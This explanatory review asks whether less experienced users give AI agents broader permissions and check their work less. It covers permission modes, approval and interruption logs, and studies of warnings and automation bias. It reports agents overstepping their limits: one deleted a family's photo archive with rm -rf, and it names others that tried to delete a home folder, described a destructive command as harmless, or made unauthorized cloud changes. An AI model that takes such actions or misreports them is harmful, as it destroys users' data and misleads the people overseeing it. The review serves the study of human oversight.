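# Do less experienced users give AI agents riskier permissions and check them less?

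## What users decide when they hand work to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending email, buying things or deleting files, often in a long series of steps that follow from one request. People in software jobs are the largest group of users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, followed by people in business and finance, the arts and media, management and science, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). These users differ widely in how well they can judge an agent's next step. But *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's help page for its agent for general computer work, tells users that they remain responsible for whatever the agent does on their behalf.

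Suppose a photographer with no software background and a software engineer each ask an agent to tidy the same picture archive. Partway through, the agent asks each of them to answer yes or no to the command `rm -rf photos`, which it describes as "Remove empty folder". In this command, `rm` deletes files, `r` includes everything inside the folder, and `f` turns off confirmation prompts. The deleted files don't go to the Trash. The agent's description is wrong, because the folder holds the only copy of a decade of pictures.

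The engineer can see something odd here, because removing an empty folder takes only `rmdir`, which fails if the folder contains anything. The photographer cannot see this but, unlike the engineer, knows that the originals are in `photos`.

Similar losses have happened. According to the AI Incident Database, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported in February 2026 that Claude Cowork had deleted about 15 years of family photos after he asked it to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. Futurism, citing the agent's own message, attributes the loss to a script that ran `rm -rf` on a folder it wrongly treated as separate and empty. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that a photographer and graphic designer in Greece lost the contents of a whole drive while Google's coding agent Antigravity was building him a tool to sort images by rating.

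### Four points of control

The photographer and the engineer both made a decision before the request appeared, perhaps without noticing. They chose which folders the agent could reach, and they chose or accepted a setting for when it must ask. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several such settings, and the deletion would go differently under each:

- In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Each such request, made while the agent works, that the user allow or deny one action is a permission prompt.
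- A mode that accepts file edits lets `rm` run without a prompt on most files inside the working folder, so the pictures would probably disappear with no question asked.
- Auto mode uses automated review: a second model checks actions before they run and lets them through, blocks them or passes them to the user. Routine steps such as reading files skip the check. Its default list of things to block includes the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.
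- A mode named `bypassPermissions` amounts to full auto-approve, a setting in which the agent's actions run without the user approving each one. A few removals, such as that of the user's entire home folder, still trigger a prompt or a refusal.

Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so a user who changes nothing may never see the prompt in the example. Cowork prompts the user before any permanent deletion, in every mode. Much of what looks like a user's choice was therefore made by whoever set the default. Experienced users sometimes rely on defaults too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had hardly changed the configuration.

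A user can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. The protection depends on what those limits are. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands delete the working folder, so it would not protect the pictures if the photographer had started the agent inside the archive.

The next point of control is the permission prompt, where users can decide about future commands as well as the current one. For a typical command, Anthropic's documentation shows four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the second answer approves the command and saves a rule that allows commands of that form in later sessions in the same project.

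To answer well, a user must also judge both what the command will do and whether it belongs to the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners' permission decisions depended on both judgments. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. That distinction matters in the case of the deletion, because both users gave the agent the technical ability to change the archive but neither asked it to destroy the originals. Destroying them is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

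Either user can also interrupt the agent. This works best when the agent gradually strays from the task, for example by opening folders nobody mentioned, because the signs build up while there is still time to act, but it works badly against a single deletion that finishes in a moment. The Cowork help page says users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and advises them to watch for unexpected files, unexpected websites and a task that keeps growing. Users may not do even that, since the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time.

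The last step is verification, which means checking that the agent's finished work is correct. The photographer may do this better than the engineer, who could look at a neat set of folders and not notice the loss. Even a user who notices it may not be able to reverse it. Claude Code has a rewind function that undoes edits made with its own file-editing tools, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it cannot undo changes made by shell commands. Davidov got his photos back through a recovery feature of Apple's iCloud, which did not depend on how carefully he supervised the agent.

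### Three claims inside one question

The suspicion that inexperienced users are less careful with agents combines three claims: they grant broader access, stop fewer bad actions, and check finished work less. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The photographer, who has never used a shell, might leave every setting at its most cautious, approve the deletion because the command is meaningless to them, and then check the archive picture by picture. The engineer might turn on full auto-approve in a sandbox that holds only copies, interrupt the agent when a strange command appears, and never open the finished archive.

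The claim about stopping bad actions needs its own measure, the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or unrequested actions that a reviewer (a person or a second model) stops. Access affects how many such actions are possible and how much each can destroy, and the catch rate determines how many go ahead. A user with a mediocre catch rate whose agent can reach only one disposable folder may run less risk than a vigilant user whose agent can reach a company's live database.

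Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets, without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review.

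These are self-reports, and every respondent was a developer. The survey is good evidence that approving actions and reviewing results are separate habits, but it doesn't show how people outside software would compare.

### What "experienced" can mean

"Experienced", like "careful", is imprecise. It can refer to at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Time on the tool is how long or how often a person has used a particular agent. A bookkeeper who has used one daily for a year to rename and file invoices has a lot of it, but may still be unable to read any of the commands in the prompts. An engineer who installed the same agent this morning has almost none, but can read the commands.

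A software background, meaning work or training in software, helps people read commands but doesn't guarantee that they will notice a dangerous one. The software company Docker describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code created a stray folder named `~` and then tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. A shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so this was an instruction to delete nearly everything the user had stored. Most programmers know this rule, but one who glances at the prompt may still think the command just removes a stray folder.

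Domain expertise is how well a person knows the subject of the task, whatever their job title, so the photographer is the expert in the picture archive. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, for example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python is an expert at a task if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about the language Rust is, in the same study, a beginner at Rust.

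In that study, a model read each session's transcript and rated the user's expertise on three signals, one of which was what the user asked the agent to verify. Asking for more checking can therefore raise a user's expertise score, which makes the ratings a poor test of whether experts verify more. The ratings can still reasonably show whether expert sessions succeed more often.

Finally, security knowledge is an understanding of how systems fail through attack or careless access. A web developer with ten years' experience may recognise `rm -rf` but not know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A bank's fraud investigator might understand that danger at once without knowing how to use the command line.

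Knowing about a danger also doesn't ensure that users review an agent's actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Most of this association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

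Different kinds of experience can affect behavior in opposite ways. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. The photographer who believes the words "Remove empty folder" is over-relying on the agent, probably because of a lack of software knowledge. An engineer on the two-hundredth prompt of the week may press yes just as fast out of habituation, which means paying less attention to a prompt after seeing many like it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this effect as "approval fatigue". As users spend more time with a tool, they can learn which requests to be suspicious of but also become less attentive to them, and the definitions don't establish which effect is larger.

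### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens that interpretation because careful users would approve those too.

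Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 harmless. The table shows how five imaginary reviewers might answer them.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Refuses only harmless commands that look unfamiliar | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
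| Recognises most harmful commands, with some false alarms | 9 | 21 | 97% | 90% |
| Refuses three requests in ten without reading them | 3 | 297 | 70% | 30% |

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully someone reviews an agent's requests. The reviewer who makes no mistakes and the one who never reads anything have approval rates only one percentage point apart. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate could be stopping nine in ten harmful requests or none of them. A low rate doesn't prove care either. The reviewer who refuses blindly has by far the lowest approval rate in the table, yet lets seven harmful actions through and blocks 297 legitimate ones.

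Approval rates are also hard to compare between novices and veterans, because the two groups may not see the same prompts. Suppose a novice and a veteran each have an agent that makes the same 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and both users judge every prompt correctly. The veteran has saved rules that let 900 of the harmless requests run without asking, and therefore sees 100 prompts and approves 90% of them. The novice has no saved rules, sees all 1,000 and approves 99%. The novice looks more permissive, even though both users blocked the same 10 requests.

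Researchers can measure how often users catch harmful requests only if they know which requests were harmful, and ordinary usage logs seldom record that. In a test with paid participants, Anthropic got around this problem by replacing one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and seeing who refused it.

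## Earlier research on warnings, app permissions and automation

Before AI agents, the closest equivalent to a permission prompt was the full-page warning that a web browser shows before opening a suspicious site. Researchers can learn more from these warnings than from ordinary agent logs. Nearly all warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (sites that trick people into giving up passwords) are correct, so a person who clicks through one is almost always taking a real risk.

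### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25,405,944 warnings. In the standard versions of the browsers, users heeded most malware and phishing warnings. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%.

Earlier laboratory studies had found warnings less effective, partly because they tested older designs and partly because people behave differently in a laboratory. In one study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. The same problem could affect any experiment in which people approve actions on a computer that isn't theirs.

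The browsers don't record how skilled a user is, so Akhawe and Felt used two stand-ins for skill: running the Linux operating system and using a "nightly" build, an unfinished version of the browser meant for advanced users. The table gives the share of warnings each group clicked through.

| Users | Malware, Firefox | Malware, Chrome | Phishing, Firefox | Phishing, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
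| Windows | 7.1% | 23.5% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Linux | 18.2% | 13.9% | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| Standard version | 7.2% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Nightly version | 7.1% | 54.8% | 25.9% | 20.4% |

Linux users ignored phishing warnings far more often than Windows users in both Chrome and Firefox. Malware is rare on Linux, which might justify ignoring a malware warning, but a fake bank page works equally well on any operating system. But Linux users ignored Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users, and people using Firefox's nightly version ignored its malware warning about as often as other Firefox users.

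Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically advanced people may feel more confident in their computer's security, be more curious about a blocked site or feel patronized by the warning. But they did not check whether Linux and nightly users are more skilled. The figures are good evidence that technical people are not reliably more careful with warnings, but weak evidence that they are less careful.

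The study also covered certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity. Many of these are false alarms caused by badly configured servers. Users clicked through 33.0% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, but part of that gap may exist because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a person who turns back from one such site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Saved rules distort the approval rates of agent users in the same way.

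How often a warning appeared also seemed to matter. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with habituation, although people may also have learned, sometimes correctly, that the common error was harmless on the sites they used.

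Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning did not clearly deter people from dismissing it. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once, when the warning appears, and then click whatever is needed.

### App permissions on Android

Unlike a browser warning, which recommends turning back, a permission request leaves the judgment to the user. Just before installing an app, Android phones in 2011 listed everything it would be able to do, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. Users could accept the whole list or cancel.

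Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. About 17% of people in each group looked at the permissions. In the observed group, 42% did not know that the installation page listed permissions.

Few people understood the permissions they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. But about half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many respondents had a rough idea of what a permission allows but not of its limits.

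Felt and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and how long people had owned an Android phone. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app scored higher, with 30% of answers correct compared with 19%, but 30% is still a poor result.

Experience had made some people less attentive. Ten of the observed participants knew about the permissions but did not look at them, and three of them volunteered that they used to look. One woman said that requests for her location had once worried her, but so many apps requested it that she gradually stopped worrying.

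A little technical knowledge did not always help either. Felt and colleagues asked participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and only 9 of 25 answered correctly. One of those who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps, but he did not know whether texting needed its own permission and assumed that two other permissions covered it. To be sure that an app cannot do something, a user has to know which permissions are missing from its list, and Android 2.2 had 134 possible permissions.

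Refusing an app did not show that a person understood permissions, either. Five observed participants could describe in detail cancelling an installation because of permissions. One of them could not correctly explain any permission of an app they used, and another could explain only two out of seven. These two resemble the imaginary reviewer who refuses commands because they look unfamiliar.

### What repetition does to attention

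Unlike these two studies, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people over time. Its experiment separates knowing that a request is dangerous from acting on that knowledge.

Researchers secretly built an app store and asked students to use it to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told participants never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. The 102 who completed at least seven days saw an average of 4.7 permission screens per weekday.

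At the start, participants rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen design rejected only 55%. They do not seem to have changed their minds about the danger. In a final questionnaire, participants rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the harmless ones at 2.0.

A second group saw screens whose appearance kept changing, for example through animation, and its rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%. Both groups had the same chance to learn that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, so attention probably explains the 21-point difference between them at the end. The second group's smaller decline could reflect either inattention or a growing belief that the warnings could be safely ignored.

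Vance and colleagues also ran a five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking. Participants' attention to warnings fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight. This experiment was much more artificial, because participants viewed 260 warnings a day from inside a scanner. In a similar study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers already dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

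None of this research compares experts with novices. It does suggest that people start paying less attention almost immediately, and that any improvement in judging requests that comes with experience has to outweigh that loss.

### Wrong advice from an AI system

Researchers have more often found that domain expertise helps. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers studying automation bias can deliberately give doctors wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions, and it can lead to over-reliance.

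In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

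| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. A hospital that used a mostly reliable AI system and tracked only average accuracy could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

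The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the results describe how doctors respond to supposed AI advice and do not translate directly to practice. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

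A newer pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues addresses both problems, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten mammogram readers looked at images alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. But when the tool flagged something harmless, readers were better than before at recognizing that there was no cancer. The article does not break down the results by experience.

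Several other recent studies find, as Dratsch and colleagues did, that wrong AI advice misleads less experienced people more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly without any AI suggestion, so the tutors may have done better because of how they treated the advice. But the difference also disappeared when the AI gave only its reasoning.

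Novices do not always follow AI advice more often than experts do. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found 11 studies that tested whether expertise changes what clinicians do with AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices, and in the other seven there was no clear relationship. Following advice less often is not necessarily better, since it could mean rejecting good advice as well as bad.

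Two other studies help separate good judgment from general distrust. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary care doctors on diagnosing ear infections. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience were harder for the AI to mislead than students were, and easier for it to correct. The study's index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI is misleading people, fell from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among these doctors. A second index, which measures how far people stick to their own wrong diagnosis when the AI could have corrected them, fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

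In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered non-experts' accuracy in judging art from 51% to 34%. Those least affected by it tended to do worse when the AI was right, so some of them were probably ignoring the AI. The same paper reports a smaller drop among professionals in a dermatology task, from 51% to 44%, although the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

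It is less clear whether people learn to judge an AI system by using it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied competitive question-answering with an optional AI teammate. Trust improved by 10% between the first and seventh rounds, which the paper interprets as players learning when to rely on the AI. Skilled players' trust also matched the AI's reliability more closely, with a gap of 8% compared with 22% for weaker players. However, quiz players usually find out quickly whether an answer was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

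### Judging one's own performance

People decide how much to check partly by how well they think the work is going, and AI assistance seems to make that harder to judge. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. People working without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT did help, but it averaged 13.7 on its own.

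Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. They rated it at 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Most also did little to test the answers. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

Fernandes and colleagues found no evidence that technical knowledge of AI protects against this overconfidence. Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, and did not solve more problems. The correlation was about 0.2 (1 would be a perfect match), so technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. This does not prove that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal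 and practical use, were not clearly related to overestimation. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a second study of 452 people, in which they offered money for accurate self-assessment.

The questionnaire asked people to rate themselves, so it may have measured confidence as much as knowledge. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) raises the same difficulty, because students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how well they managed their use of AI in a science task or how well they performed. The paper advises caution about this null result, but the result is a reason to doubt that an agent could predict how carefully someone will check its work by asking how experienced they are.

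### How agent permissions differ

An agent's permission prompt works both as a warning and as AI advice, which these studies examined separately. It interrupts the user for a decision, as a browser warning does, but the agent has also chosen the action and usually describes it. A browser's malware warning is meant to make the user turn back, whereas "Remove empty folder" gives the photographer a reason to go ahead. Refusing the agent is also more disruptive than heeding a browser warning, because it holds up work that the user asked for.

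Agents can also ask for permission much more often, and usually for something harmless. Participants in the app store experiment saw fewer than five permission screens a day, and more than a third of those screens listed a forbidden permission. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes. This should make habituation worse, but only experiments with agents can show whether users catch a smaller share of risky requests as a session goes on.

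Agents' commands are also harder to understand than app permissions. Android had a fixed list of permissions in fairly ordinary words, and most people still misunderstood them. An agent can write an unlimited variety of commands, and a harmful one may not look like those a user has learned to recognize as dangerous. Someone who knows that `rm` deletes files may not notice the danger in `rsync --delete`, which copies one folder to another and removes anything in the destination that is missing from the source.

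The radiologists were judging mistakes about mammograms, the subject they knew best. Many people who use agents are, like the photographer, experts in the task but not in the commands that carry it out. The radiologists' results are therefore probably a better guide to how well these users check finished work than to how well they answer permission prompts.

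## Usage logs: approvals, interruptions and delegation

Usage logs show how people handle agents on their own computers, with their own files and deadlines, so they largely avoid the laboratory effects that complicated research on browser warnings. But most available logs come from coding agents, often from the companies that sell those agents, and they record what users did but not what they noticed.

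### Permissions and time on the tool

More experienced Claude Code users let it do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, both in Claude Code and in software that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady growth in trust.

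This appears to contradict the idea that inexperienced users grant broader access, but Claude Code at that time asked for approval of each action by default, so newcomers had a cautious setting unless they changed it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. The default for individual and team subscribers changed to auto mode in August 2026, so a repeat of the study today might find a smaller difference between newcomers and experienced users, or even a reversed one.

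The figures also describe different groups of people, because only those who keep using Claude Code reach 750 sessions. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use full auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit and everyone else stays, the share using full auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40%, even though nobody changed a setting. This could easily happen to some degree, since people who dislike approving every step can either change the setting or stop using the agent.

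People who keep using an agent also tend to be those who already coded more. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers who could try GitHub's agent Copilot CLI in early 2026. They counted engineers who used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days as having stayed. The odds of staying were 31% higher for engineers who had previously created two or more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) a week than for those who had created none. Career stage and years at the company mattered much less.

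The most experienced users in Anthropic's data must have used Claude Code very heavily. The study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about a bookkeeper who opens an agent twice a week for years, or about the effect of software background, which is separate from time on the tool.

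### What interruptions show

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic argues that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users who approve each action in advance rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same figures more skeptically, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

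The change in settings alone probably doesn't explain the increase. If newcomers and experienced users interrupted equally often under each setting, but experienced users used full auto-approve in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under full auto-approve and only 1% under manual approval for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. This calculation assumes that sessions have the same number of turns under both settings, but a gap that large seems unlikely in any case, so experienced users probably interrupt more often even under the same setting.

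A higher interruption rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean experienced users are watching more closely, because turns differ in length. For example, a user who interrupts 5% of turns, with 10 actions per turn, interrupts once every 200 actions, while a user who interrupts 9% of turns, with 20 actions per turn, interrupts about once every 220. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

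Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The employees were presumably gaining experience, but the agent was also improving, so either or both could explain the drop.

Whether interruptions work as a safety check depends on why people interrupt. Anthropic had its model Claude infer the reasons from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

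Most interruptions seem to be ordinary steering. None of these published categories is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, though interruptions for that reason could be among the corrections or the roughly one-third of interruptions that the categories don't cover. Anthropic doesn't break the reasons down by experience, so experienced users might interrupt for safety more often than new users do.

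Logs from outside Anthropic suggest that users object to an agent's work far more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code users there interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work.

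These frequent objections did not keep security flaws out of the code. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users objected about as often as in other sessions, but those sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.15 when the agent and the developer shared the writing and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. An automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

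Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and overreached in about 10%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

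Safety problems also occurred outside that 10%. Some of the violated instructions concerned destructive commands, such as unauthorized changes to cloud systems that put user data at risk. But about 90% of all the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, without causing irreversible damage.

These records contain only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so they don't show what share of all problems developers caught. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is therefore reasonable evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention, but weak evidence that they stop more harmful actions. Wu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that researchers know little about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy approve actions more carefully.

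### Approvals, plans and saved rules

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than individual commands.

The comparison shows that users are willing to say no, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from inattention, since most prompts are routine. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and doing so before the work has begun wastes little effort.

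Plans may also be easier to judge than permission prompts. A photographer who can't interpret `rm -rf photos` can object to a plan to "delete the original files after copying them". Domain expertise could therefore protect people when they review plans, even if it doesn't help them with prompts. Anthropic's figures can't confirm this because they don't show who rejected which plans.

The approval rate may have risen over time. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, an article about the introduction of auto mode, cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. An increase could be due to habituation or to better agents that make fewer objectionable requests.

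Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. If these are shares of all users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who created a rule created a very broad one.

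Anthropic considers a rule that allows Python essentially equivalent to one that allows all commands, although it looks narrower. Under the rule `Bash(python:*)`, the agent could delete the photographer's archive without a prompt by running a one-line Python program, even if the user had never allowed `rm`. Some people who created these rules may not have realized how much they were permitting. A software background would help people see this, although many who write such rules by hand presumably have one.

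Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure groups people who turned off nearly all prompts with anyone who once chose not to be asked again about a command that lists files. A more direct measure of full auto-approve is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25%.

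Anthropic does not break any of these figures down by experience. Long-time users would probably have more saved rules than newcomers even if both groups were equally careful, because they have had more time to create them. The share of users with a manually created shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but either existing users adding rules or newer users creating them sooner could explain this.

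### Domain expertise and delegation

The best log data on domain expertise come from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Each session was rated for expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The table compares sessions rated novice with those rated higher.

| Measure | Novice | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
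| Agent's actions per user prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Agent's words per user prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions that ended in verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Experts got much more work out of each instruction, but that doesn't mean they gave the agent broader permissions. The figures don't show whether users had to approve actions such as reading a file or running a command, so an expert whose instruction led to 12 actions may have reviewed every one.

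Other differences between the sessions also seem to account for much of the difference in output. Before any adjustment, experts' instructions produced more than twice as many actions and about five times as many words as novices' did. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more words, or about 40% more actions and 60% more words over the four steps from novice to expert.

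Long chains of actions can result from either careful or careless delegation. An expert might specify a job precisely, while someone else might leave the whole plan to the agent. In the typical session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), and the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The agent took about 8 actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself.

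The ratings aren't independent evidence that experts check more, because one of the three signals they were based on was what users asked the agent to verify. The other two were how precisely the user gave directions and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user.

The measure of success has a similar problem, because asking for tests can raise both a user's expertise rating and the chance that a success counts as verified. A success is verified if a model judges the session successful and finds at least one firm piece of evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since a gap also appears in the looser measure of at least partial success. But that measure also depends on a model's reading of the same transcript.

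Over-reliance could also make some novice sessions look more successful than they were. If a novice thanks the agent for a spreadsheet that contains an error, the thanks could count as evidence of success. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work after the session ended.

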